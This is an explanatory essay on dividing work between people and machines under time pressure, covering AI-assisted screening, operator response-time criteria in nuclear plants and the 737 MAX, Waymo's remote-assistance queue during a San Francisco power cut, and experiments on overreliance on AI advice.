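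In breast screening, a machine and a person may miss the same cases. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite earlier studies of the program used in the Swedish trial. The program gave its top score to 87 to 90 per cent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45 per cent of those diagnosed between screenings. Under the trial's rule, the other 55 per cent would have had just one reader. Some of those cancers were probably not yet visible, so no routing rule could have caught them.

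### People who see only the hard cases

Once a machine takes the easy cases, a specialist's results look worse even if their skill has not changed. In the 200-scan example, the specialist is wrong on 5 per cent of the 50 scans they read, while the machine would be wrong on almost 12 per cent of those same scans. But the machine is wrong on only about 3 per cent of the 150 scans it keeps, so a manager who compared that figure with the specialist's 5 per cent might decide to send the specialist fewer scans.

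The specialist's skill may also change. A full day of difficult scans is more tiring than a mixed one, and a specialist who rarely sees a normal scan may lose their sense of what normal looks like. The specialist's error rates in the table would then be too low, because they date from when the specialist read every scan.

Some routing methods allow for changes in an expert's accuracy. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person's accuracy as changing with the work they have already done and sets lower and upper limits on their workload. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a rule on simulated experts who drift between perfect accuracy and random guessing and are not always available. A hospital using either method would still have to measure how its own specialists' accuracy changes over a day.

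Sorting cases can sometimes improve people's judgment. In the Swedish trial, radiologists could see each scan's risk score. Hernström and colleagues wanted them to know that cancer was rare among low-risk scans and more common among high-risk ones, so that they would raise fewer false alarms in the first group and miss fewer cancers in the second. But the radiologists still read tens of thousands of low-risk scans, so the trial does not show what happens when people no longer see any easy cases.

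### Hard cases that arrive together

A department that plans for an average of 50 scans a day passed to the specialist may get many more, because whatever makes one case hard often affects others. Suppose a software update moves 80 scans a day from the high-confidence group to the low-confidence one, and they have the low-confidence group's error rates. The specialist's list grows from 50 to 130, almost 11 hours' work. If the specialist reads only 50, the machine handles the other 80 and makes about seven more errors than the specialist would have.

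The department therefore has to choose between fixing the confidence threshold, which lets the specialist's workload vary on a bad day, and fixing the number of cases the specialist takes, which lets accuracy vary instead. Even a carefully calibrated score can produce an unexpected workload. The program in the Swedish trial was set to give about 10 per cent of scans the top score, but only 7.2 per cent received it. At 10 per cent, the radiologists would have had about 1,500 more second readings to do.

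The department can leave the extra screening scans until the next day, but an emergency cannot wait. Neither comparative advantage nor the basic rule accounts for when an answer arrives, so the rule could send an emergency to a specialist who would answer too late. A machine that answers in time would then be the better choice, even if it is right only 60 per cent of the time.

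## Testing whether a person can respond in time

Before giving a person any function that has a deadline, a designer should run a time test on it. The person passes if

time available > time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + margin.

The time available ends at the last moment when action still helps, which is often well before the harm. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour) when a crate falls onto the road 60 metres ahead. The car would hit the crate in 3 seconds, but it needs about 29 metres to stop, so the driver has to start braking within the first 31 metres, or about 1.6 seconds. A driver who starts braking after 1 second stops 11 metres short of the crate, and one who starts after 1.5 seconds stops about a metre short. If the crate falls 45 metres ahead, the time available is only 0.8 seconds, and both drivers hit it.

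### How long people take

Someone waiting to press a button when a light comes on starts to move about 0.2 seconds after it does. Drivers usually take 1 to 1.5 seconds to begin emergency braking, because they also have to recognise the danger and move a foot to the pedal. The disoriented pilots in the 1951 report took about as long to start levelling their aircraft. Operators in the control room of a nuclear plant can take minutes to diagnose a fault, because a single fault may set off many alarms.

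A designer should take response times from people in the same situation as the eventual user. For example, a driver who has to take back control from an automated car may need longer to respond than one who was already steering.

Estimating each step separately also shows where a designer can save time. Suppose operators have 15 minutes to deal with a fault. They need 30 seconds to notice the alarm, 8 minutes to find the cause, 2 minutes to choose a procedure and 3 minutes to carry it out. The total is 13.5 minutes, so they fail the test if the designer wants a 3-minute margin. A display that halved the time to find the cause would save 4 minutes, enough for the operators to pass, whereas a louder alarm that halved the time to notice would save only 15 seconds.

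### Why averages mislead

Most people respond to an event within a fairly narrow range of times, but a few take much longer. Researchers often describe such times with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the response time follows a bell curve. Suppose the median response time is 4 seconds, the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.5, and the time available is 8 seconds. The average response takes about 4.5 seconds, so 8 seconds looks generous. But the share of people who miss the limit is

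1 − Φ((ln 8 − ln 4) / 0.5) = 1 − Φ(1.39) ≈ 0.08,

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. About 8 per cent of people, or one in 12, respond too late.

To reduce that to one person in 100, the designer would need to allow about 13 seconds, and to reduce it to one in 1,000, about 19 seconds, almost five times the median. A margin set as a fixed percentage of the average can therefore give much less protection than it seems. It's safer to decide first how many late responses the system can tolerate, then find the time within which enough people respond.

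Reducing the spread of response times can help more than making everyone faster. If training cut the median from 4 seconds to 3, the share of late responses would fall from 8 to 2.5 per cent. If training instead left the median at 4 seconds but reduced the standard deviation of the logarithm of response time to 0.3, the share would fall to 1 per cent.

The time available may vary too. If its median is 8 seconds and its spread is the same as that of the response times, the share of late responses doubles to about 16 per cent, assuming the two times vary independently. The share will be higher if the events that leave the least time are also the most confusing.

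A small trial can easily miss people who respond too slowly. If ten people all respond within the limit, the share who would miss it could still be as high as 26 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. To show at the same level that no more than 1 per cent would miss it, a designer needs to test about 300 people and have all of them respond in time.

### Time rules in nuclear regulation

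Before there is a plant or a crew to test, designers of nuclear plants have to decide which safety actions to leave to operators. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), a standard known as ANSI/ANS-58.8, sets minimum response times that designers have to assume for operators. If the safety analysis shows that an action can wait that long, designers may rely on an operator to take it. Otherwise they have to make the action automatic or redesign the system.

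The conference paper *Revision to criteria for safety-related operator actions* describes these requirements as simple ones for preliminary design, with conservative margins and delays built in. Designers assume a slow crew and check whether the plant would stay safe, so they don't need to predict how fast a good crew would be.

Later editions divide the response time into parts and put more weight on checking it. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (1994) has separate intervals for diagnosing the event and for operating the controls, and a section on using performance data. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how to validate and track the time requirements. These checks matter because a crew that met a limit when the plant opened may not meet it after the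 equipment or staff have changed.

German rules require automatic systems to keep a nuclear plant safe for the first 30 minutes of any accident its designers must plan for, without any action by the operators. Similarly, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation advises its inspectors in *Early initiation of safety systems* that a plant's safety should not depend on operator action for about 30 minutes after instruments first indicate that protective action is needed.

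Operators can act sooner under such a rule, but the design can't depend on it. They have time to find out what is wrong, and are less likely to make a hurried mistake that turns a small fault into a serious one. However, designers may have to automate actions that a crew could easily perform in ten minutes. Assuming a 30-minute delay for every event can also make common, mild faults look more dangerous than they are.

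A fixed period gives less protection when the first indication comes late. With the automatic device that hid a leak, for example, operators would still have 30 minutes after the alarm, but the plant might already have used up much of its reserve.

The United States considered requiring more automation. NRC's *Item B-17* describes a safety issue that its staff identified in 1978, when some plants relied on operators to switch the source of emergency cooling water after a pipe broke. The operators had to switch it before a storage tank ran dry, and the time they had depended on the size of the break.

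In a 1982 analysis, the staff assumed that trained operators would fail at 1 in 100 urgent actions and 1 in 1,000 less urgent ones, while automatic controls would fail 1 time in 10,000. Automating an urgent action would therefore make failure 100 times less likely, and automating a less urgent one 10 times less likely. The staff still expected more total benefit from automating some of the less urgent ones, because operators performed half of the less urgent actions but only a tenth of the urgent ones.

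These failure rates were assumptions, and the staff warned that a more detailed analysis could change their comparison of benefits and costs by a factor of 10 to 100. In 2000 the NRC closed the issue without new requirements, concluding that better training, simulators and emergency procedures, among other measures, had dealt with the concern. The new procedures tell operators how to respond to symptoms such as falling pressure, so they can start protecting the plant before diagnosing the fault. This shortens the time spent understanding the situation, which is usually the longest step in a control room.

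### The four-second assumption in the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing made a much less cautious assumption about pilots when it designed the 737 MAX. The plane had larger engines than earlier 737s, and under some conditions they tended to push its nose up. Boeing added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, so a faulty sensor could make it push the nose down in normal flight. Boeing relied on the pilots to notice and correct this.

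The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of US and foreign aviation authorities, traces the time Boeing allowed pilots to respond back to guidance for test flights. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, had advised test pilots how long to wait before correcting a fault, often 1 second to recognise the problem and 3 seconds to react. The delay was meant to make tests more realistic, but manufacturers seemed to treat it as evidence that an ordinary pilot would respond correctly within 4 seconds.

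MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, or 1.08 degrees in 4 seconds. Boeing expected a pilot to overcome that much movement without difficulty, so the safety of the design depended on the pilot responding within 4 seconds.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the figure. In several FAA studies, private and other non-airline pilots took many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction. Airline pilots in a NASA study also took much longer than the times in the guidance, even when they expected the event. Test pilots know which fault is coming and how to respond, whereas a pilot on an ordinary flight expects no fault. The 3-second reaction time also dated from a period when crews watched the autopilot constantly, which they had less reason to do as autopilots became more reliable.

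A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US transport accident investigator, helped investigate both crashes, and its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes what the crews did. On the Ethiopian flight, the first unwanted movement lasted 9 seconds. The captain began to correct it about 12 seconds after it started, three times as long as Boeing had allowed, and corrected it only partially.

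The Lion Air crew corrected the stabiliser more than 20 times in six minutes but did not fully counter its last few movements. They evidently noticed that something was pushing the nose down and knew how to push it back, but they did not disconnect the system that was moving the stabiliser. A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem, and the crew then disconnected the system and landed safely, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. A test that timed only the pilots' reactions to each movement would have missed the slowest step, understanding the cause.

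The Ethiopian crew did use the switches that disconnected the system, but the aircraft was still badly out of balance. Flight data suggest that the switches were back on about half a minute before the crash. MCAS then pushed the nose down again. Even a correct response can come too late if the aircraft is already hard to control.

The NTSB objected to Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and to the way Boeing had tested this, but it did not criticise the 4-second figure itself. In the simulator, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have done but did not reproduce the faulty sensor. The pilots therefore did not face the fault's other effects, which included a shaking control column and warnings that the speed and height readings disagreed. The crews in the accidents had to deal with all of these at once.

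The NTSB recommended that the FAA require Boeing and other manufacturers to consider how every alert that might accompany a fault would affect the pilots. It also asked the FAA to develop better methods for checking assumptions about how pilots respond. In the time test, extra alerts increase the time pilots need to understand what is wrong, even if each alert is accurate and easy to notice.

Boeing's assumption about response time followed accepted FAA standards, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, so the standards were partly at fault. But Boeing also had evidence against the assumption. CBS News reported that a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS movement in a simulator in 2012, and described the result as "catastrophic". One slow response doesn't show how slow pilots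 are in general, but a test pilot would normally be faster than average. Boeing later acknowledged that its assumptions about response time were wrong.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA told pilots how to recognise and handle the fault. It concluded that 99 crews in 100 could then respond successfully within 10 seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). The agency also projected as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the model's service life if the problem remained. A large fleet makes so many flights that even a rare fault will happen repeatedly. If it happened 300 times, a failure rate of 1 in 100 would mean three accidents.

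Congress changed the law after the crashes. Once the FAA has issued the necessary regulations, a manufacturer seeking approval for a new large airliner will have to show that it used realistic assumptions about how long pilots take to respond. The law requires these assumptions to rest on test data, analysis or another technical method (quoted in GAMA, 2023). GAMA, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, wants manufacturers to test representative pilots in realistic conditions, including the effect of surprise, and to change the design if the pilots are too slow. In a presentation, the FAA (2021) said that it was starting a review of research on pilots' response times.

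### When many requests arrive at once

A person who can answer one request in time may be too slow if many arrive together. Suppose a company's driverless taxis sometimes send requests to remote helpers to confirm a planned action. If the company has 20 helpers and each request takes one of them 30 seconds, together they can answer 40 requests a minute.

If 60 requests arrive every minute and the helpers can answer 40, the queue grows by 20 a minute and reaches 200 after ten minutes. A new request then waits 200 ÷ 40 = 5 minutes before a helper looks at it. In general, if *r* requests arrive each minute and the helpers can answer only *c*, a request that arrives after *t* minutes waits (*r* − *c*)*t* ÷ *c* minutes. The time test for each request must therefore include the time it spends in the queue.

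Suppose a car can wait one minute before it starts to block traffic. The queue reaches 40 requests, or one minute's work, after two minutes. The time test also applies to the company's managers, who have those two minutes to notice the surge and respond. If the surge lasts ten minutes and requests then fall to 30 a minute, the helpers can reduce the queue by only 10 a minute, so clearing it takes another 20 minutes.

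Delays start before the helpers reach full capacity. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait is about 1 second at 30 requests a minute but about 23 seconds at 38 a minute. A company that planned for helpers to be busy 95 per cent of the time would save money on ordinary days but have almost no spare capacity for a surge.

Whether cars get an answer in time also depends on the order in which the helpers respond. If they answer the oldest request first, every answer comes too late once the queue takes more than a minute to clear, even though they are working as fast as they can. If they answer the newest first, many cars get an answer in time, but the ones already blocking the road stay there.

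As with hard scans, one cause can produce many requests. A power cut can cause hundreds of cars to send the same request within minutes, and the cars that stop may block others, which then send requests too.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo had hundreds of driverless taxis in the city, and some stopped in the middle of intersections with their hazard lights flashing.

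Waymo gave its explanation three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world*. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross, but they sometimes send a person a request to confirm that it is safe to cross. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut. However, the power cut caused a spike in requests, and the backlog delayed some answers, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

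The 7,000 crossings are good evidence that the cars could usually handle a dark signal, but not that the system as a whole could handle thousands of such crossings on one day. City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage*). Dividing the stops by the crossings would not give a failure rate, because a car might have stopped more than once, or stopped for a traffic jam rather than a signal.

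Some of the stopped cars obstructed emergency services. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 5:46 p.m. the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that a Waymo representative told a state regulator such obstructions had happened in a "small number of instances".

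The city also had trouble reaching Waymo. Its dispatchers, who could have told the company which cars to move first, called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* describes one wait of 53 minutes.

Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Koopman thought Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended its service as soon as they had trouble. The company was still telling reporters at 4 p.m. that its cars were running, and it paused the service at 6 p.m.

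In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, also suggested that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected the helpers' advice. A lost connection is plausible, because Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut disrupted mobile networks too. Smith also raised the possibility that the industry has poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many, which could make delays grow even faster than a shortage of helpers would.

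Waymo's explanation is consistent with a shortage of helpers, but also with poor management of the queue. In its account, the company did not say how many requests it received, how many helpers it had or how long they took to answer, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay more helpers would have prevented. Some cars were blocking others, so helpers may have needed to free the blocking cars first instead of answering requests in the order they arrived.

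Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. It also promised to refine its confirmation checks, improve its emergency plans and update its training for emergency services. In the invented example, reducing requests from 60 to 40 a minute would stop the queue growing, and so would hiring ten more helpers. But with fewer checks, a person has fewer chances to catch a car's mistake. Waymo did not say how often its helpers had corrected a car, so it is hard to judge how much this change might reduce safety.

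Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, wanted the federal government to require companies to keep backup remote staff for major failures. She and Koopman also wanted companies to meet extra conditions once their fleets passed a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. Those conditions would address the weakness in Waymo's original check, which suited a small fleet but became a bottleneck as the fleet grew. Waymo apologised for the disruption at a later city hearing and agreed that the city was relying too much on emergency workers to move disabled cars, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

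Better information about power cuts does not help with other events that stop many cars at once. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reported that in November 2026 several Waymo cars caused traffic jams in San Francisco because they could not get through flooded streets, and that the company paused its service there. Less than a week later, Waymo decided to pause rides across the Bay Area before the next storms arrived, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Its managers could decide before any car was stuck because they had a weather forecast.

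## How deadlines change decisions made with machine advice

When a person has little time to work a case out alone, designers often compromise by having the machine advise and the person decide. On the ten-level scale of automation, this arrangement covers levels 2 to 5, where nothing happens until the person acts. It lets a hospital use a fast program and still have a doctor responsible for every diagnosis.

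The compromise depends on the person adding judgement to the advice. A specialist with an hour to spare may notice that a program has mistaken an old scar for a tumour, but with only a minute left may accept whatever the program suggests. Accepting wrong advice is called overreliance, and rejecting correct advice underreliance. Most experiments on AI advice have not put participants under time pressure, so the average results for people and AI working together are a poor guide to emergencies.

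### Advice before or after a first answer

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which online workers prescribed medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, so every case was a logic puzzle. An AI system recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. A second-best choice earned half a mark, so the AI alone scored 70 per cent.

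Some participants saw the recommendation together with the puzzle. Others had to answer first and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. A third group received no advice. To create time pressure, the researchers showed one clock for the whole session and another that counted down 60 seconds for each puzzle. Answers after 60 seconds still counted, so the countdown was not a real deadline.

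In the first experiment, 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. Those who saw the advice first accepted 51 per cent of the poor recommendations without the clocks and 56 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. But participants who had worked with the clocks kept working fast once the clocks were gone, so many of the blocks without clocks were hurried too. In the second experiment, each of 316 participants therefore worked either with or without the clocks for 20 minutes.

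| When the advice appeared | Clocks | Score | Seconds per puzzle | Poor advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 66% | 86 | – |
| Never | Yes | 51% | 44 | – |
| With the puzzle | No | 77% | 76 | 41% |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| After a first answer | No | 79% | 79 | 36% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 76% | 55 | 44% |

Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first were 14 seconds faster per puzzle than those who had to answer first. They accepted more of the poor advice, but both groups scored about the same. When the advice is usually good, accepting it quickly does little to lower scores because people also accept more of the right answers. Time pressure hurt performance far more among people who had no advice.

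People also differed in how much they relied on the AI. Swaroop and colleagues could use the first ten minutes to predict who would overrely on it in the second ten. The half of participants who overrelied less did better with advice than either the AI alone or people without advice. The other half did not clearly beat the AI under time pressure.

### Experts under time pressure

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each image, which helps a laboratory decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. Each participant judged 20 images alone, then again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images had a 10-second countdown.

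The researchers measured how much weight each person put on the AI's estimate. They divided the change in the person's estimate by that change plus the remaining distance to the AI's estimate. If a pathologist first said 40 per cent, the AI said 60 and the pathologist settled on 50, the weight is 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5. The average weight rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it.

This measure counts any change as a response to the AI. A pathologist who moved from 40 to 30, away from the AI, would still score 10 ÷ (10 + 30) = 0.25. But in a regression that accounts for direction, the AI's estimate also had more influence under time pressure, and its coefficient rose from 0.41 to 0.48. Some of the increase was reasonable, because the pathologists' own estimates were worse when they were rushed. Without the AI, their average error was 13.6 percentage points when they had time and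 15.3 when they did not. With the AI, it was 11.7 and 12.2.

The advice looks less helpful at the 25 per cent threshold that one kind of DNA test requires. Out of 560 judgements, following the AI moved 29 from the wrong side of the threshold to the right side, and 38 from right to wrong. Half of those 38 were hurried, so time pressure did not make such reversals more common. The hurried ones were 27.8 points from the truth, compared with 19.4 for the others, but with only 19 in each group, that difference could be chance.

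More experienced participants relied less on the AI. The weight they gave its advice fell by about 0.06 with each step up the researchers' four bands of experience, from under 5 years to over 15. This difference is as large as the effect of the countdown. Hurried participants apparently did not feel more reliant on the AI. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), an earlier paper on what appear to be the same 560 judgements, reports confidence of 3.63 on a five-point scale with the countdown and 3.65 without it.

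Emergency doctors often decide before the advice arrives. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases of badly injured children. The clinicians listened to a spoken report of about 90 seconds and had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases they had no support, in others a display collected the key facts, and in the rest the display also gave recommendations at the end of the report. The researchers set the recommendations to be right 75 per cent of the time.

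Clinicians' odds of making a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with facts and recommendations as with no support. The facts alone made no clear difference. In 134 of the 408 decisions due to come with a recommendation, the clinician answered and moved on before it appeared. Clinicians changed a wrong answer to a right one only 15 times after a correct recommendation, and changed to a wrong answer twice after a wrong one.

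So few changes probably cannot explain the whole improvement. The answers clinicians settled on before the recommendation appeared were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent at the same stage when the display gave only facts. The screens were identical at that point, so some of the gain may be chance. Every clinician worked under a time limit, so the experiment does not show how they would have used the advice with more time.

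### Which part of the decision is short of time

In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied how much time people had before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. Participants studied a problem, gave a first answer, saw the suggestion and then made a final decision. They generally kept their first answers, but followed the AI more often when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of having less time before the suggestion depended on the task.

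This seems to contradict the finding that hurried people rely more on advice. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest an explanation based on an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, in which people saw the AI's prediction at the start and were more likely to move away from a wrong one when they had more time. In both experiments, people short of time stayed closer to whatever came first, which was the AI's answer in the Rastogi experiment and their own in the other.

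In Haduong and Smith (2024), *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, 302 online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, saw an AI's opinion and could then change their answers. When they earned a bonus only for answering correctly within 30 seconds, they became worse at both accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. A tendency to keep their first answers when hurried would not explain this result, because it would have made them reject more wrong advice as well as more right advice. The effect was clearest when the AI's opinion came with an explanation written by ChatGPT, which could write one for either answer.

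Participants also hurried more than they needed to. They averaged about 20 seconds per review with the time limit and about 30 without it, and even the slower pace would just have met the limit.

In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), seventeen people watched the view from a simulated drone at night and had 2.5 seconds to say whether each object on the ground was a target. A coloured marker showed the AI's advice. In some blocks of trials, the advice appeared at once and was right 78 per cent of the time. In others, it appeared 0.9 to 1.6 seconds later and was right 90 per cent of the time. When the AI was wrong, people were right 50.2 per cent of the time with the instant advice and 61.1 per cent with the delayed advice.

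The researchers attribute the lower figure to "blind compliance". But with only two possible answers, someone who always followed wrong advice would score close to zero, and a score of 50 per cent could equally come from guessing. The delay may have helped by giving people time to look for themselves, but speed and accuracy changed together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered.

Adding more people may not correct these errors if they all see the same advice. The researchers combined the participants' answers into simulated teams of eight. When the instant advice was wrong, these teams were right only 74 per cent of the time, but with the delayed advice they were always right.

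### Longer deadlines and higher stakes

The same thing can happen with deadlines of hours. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had 40 freelance developers build small web applications within either one hour or four, using any AI tools they liked. The researchers recorded each developer's steps and used an AI model to estimate how many steps the same work would have taken by hand. The score is the share of steps saved, so a developer who took 10 steps instead of 16 would score 0.375. The average score was 0.308 with four hours and 0.451 with one.

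Developers with one hour used the AI's output with little or no change in 26 per cent of their recorded interactions with it, compared with 12 per cent for those with four hours. They also rejected it less often. This does not show that their applications were worse, and relying on the tools may have been the only way to finish. But a developer who does not read the code may lose the saved time later, when something breaks.

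Taking more time over a decision does not always reduce overreliance, at least when people slow down because the stakes are high. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026), 52 online participants diagnosed a bone disease in X-rays of virtual creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. One group was told that the disease was mild and that they could lose a small bonus. The other was told that it was life-threatening and that they could lose a bonus three times as large. Neither group had a time limit. The high-stakes group took longer over each decision with the AI, but overrelied on it more and was no more accurate.

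In the low-stakes group, people who were right at first and then saw wrong advice were more likely to keep their answer if they took longer. The odds roughly tripled with each standard deviation of extra time. Johnson writes that in the high-stakes group, longer deliberation went with more reliance on wrong advice. But the estimates combine to an odds ratio of almost 1 (3.09 × 0.32), so extra time made no difference there. People choose how long to think, and may think longest about the cases they find hardest, so neither result shows what a longer deadline would do.

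Haduong and Smith saw a similar tendency when they deducted 80 cents for each wrong answer. In two of their three groups, participants became somewhat more likely to abandon a right answer after wrong advice, perhaps because people who fear a costly mistake prefer to share the blame with the machine.

### Why hurried people lean on advice

Anchoring is the tendency to start from the first piece of information and adjust away from it too little. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that a recommendation works as an anchor, and that a person short of time stops adjusting sooner. This can happen even when the person knows the advice might be wrong. The pathologists put less weight on poor advice than on good advice, but they did not ignore it.

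Stress can also narrow attention, leaving a person with less information about the case to check the advice against. Some of the 25 ambulance clinicians interviewed for *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) described this as tunnel vision. The paper also cites a simulated heart emergency in which highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but communicated less well and remembered less about the case afterwards. Practice may therefore protect a routine response better than it protects the judgement needed to notice that the machine is wrong.

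Checking a recommendation can take as long as solving the problem, so a person with ten cases waiting has good reason to skip the check. This can be sensible under the threshold account of decision-making, in which a person commits once the odds in favour of an option reach a certain level. If a machine is right 75 per cent of the time, the odds that its advice is correct are 3 to 1. Someone hurried enough to commit at those odds could accept the advice without looking at the case, while someone with time to wait for odds of 19 to 1 would still need a good deal of evidence.

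However, Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on automation when time was short. Reading and weighing advice takes time, so a person who already has an answer may save time by ignoring the machine. The experiments so far do not separate the causes of higher and lower reliance well enough for a designer to predict whether time pressure will increase or reduce reliance in a new job.

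### When following the advice is the right response

People can accept a lot of poor advice and still score higher than they would alone. Someone who copied every recommendation in the alien puzzles would have accepted all the poor advice and still scored 70 per cent, well above the 51 per cent that hurried people scored alone. A high rate of overreliance therefore does not by itself show that people are using advice badly, and a better test is whether the person and the machine together do better than the machine would alone.

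The table shows this comparison for three of the timed experiments. The drone figures combine the results for right and wrong advice, weighted by how often each occurred.

| Experiment | Machine alone | Person alone, hurried | Person with advice, hurried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice first | 70% | 51% | 74% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice after a first answer | 70% | 51% | 76% |
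| Mastrianni and colleagues, facts and recommendations | 75% | About 56% | 64–68% |
| Baker and colleagues, instant advice | 78% | Not tested | About 79% |
| Baker and colleagues, delayed advice | 90% | Not tested | About 87% |

People in a hurry added a few points to the machine's score in the puzzles and almost nothing with the drone's instant advice. In the other two cases, the machine would have done better alone. The researchers chose how accurate each machine was, so these figures aren't evidence about real medical or military systems. They suggest that a person under pressure does not reliably improve on a good machine's advice.

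The more accurate a machine is, the harder it is for a hurried person to improve the results by checking its advice. Suppose the machine is right in 70 of 100 cases and the person wrongly rejects 5 per cent of its right answers, which loses 3.5 cases. To make up for that, the person has to correct at least 12 per cent of the machine's 30 errors. If the machine were right in 90 cases, the same rate of wrong rejections would lose 4.5 cases, and the person would have to correct at least 45 per cent of its ten errors.

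A real deadline makes checking even less attractive. In the alien puzzles, late answers still counted. Suppose instead that answers after 60 seconds were worthless, that average times stayed as Swaroop and colleagues measured them, and that individual times varied as in the earlier lognormal example, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for the logarithm of time.

| What the person does | Score if late answers count | Answers after 60 seconds | Score if late answers are worthless |
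|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the machine at once | 70% | 0% | 70% |
| Ignores the machine | 51% | 19% | 41% |
| Sees the advice, then checks it | 74% | 16% | 62% |
| Answers first, then sees the advice | 76% | 34% | 50% |

The way of using the advice that is most accurate without a deadline becomes worse than following the advice when there is one. With a real deadline, people would probably speed up, so fewer answers would be late than assumed in the table, but they would also make more mistakes. A person who saw the advice first, checked it for as long as time allowed and then submitted the machine's answer would do better than with any of the four methods, at about 73 per cent, but would have to keep track of the time while working on the case.

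Following the machine makes sense only if people know how accurate it is on similar cases. In the hotel experiment, the researchers chose reviews on which the AI was right exactly half the time, so following it was no better than tossing a coin.

### When to show advice and when to ask for an answer first

If a deadline is short and the machine has proved more accurate than a hurried person, the designer should usually show its advice at the start. When there is more time, asking the person for an answer before showing the advice makes them more likely to examine the case. In the imaging department, a specialist reading a suspected stroke might see the program's result with the scan, while a specialist with five days for a complex review would record a diagnosis before seeing the program's.

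The difficulty of the case also matters. Another group in the alien experiments received a random mix of advice before answering, advice after answering and no advice. Under time pressure, members who tended to overrely on the advice scored 55 per cent on hard puzzles when they saw it first and 70 per cent when they had to answer first. On easy puzzles, answering first only slowed them down. Swaroop and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, but it suggests asking people to answer first when the machine is unsure, if there is time.

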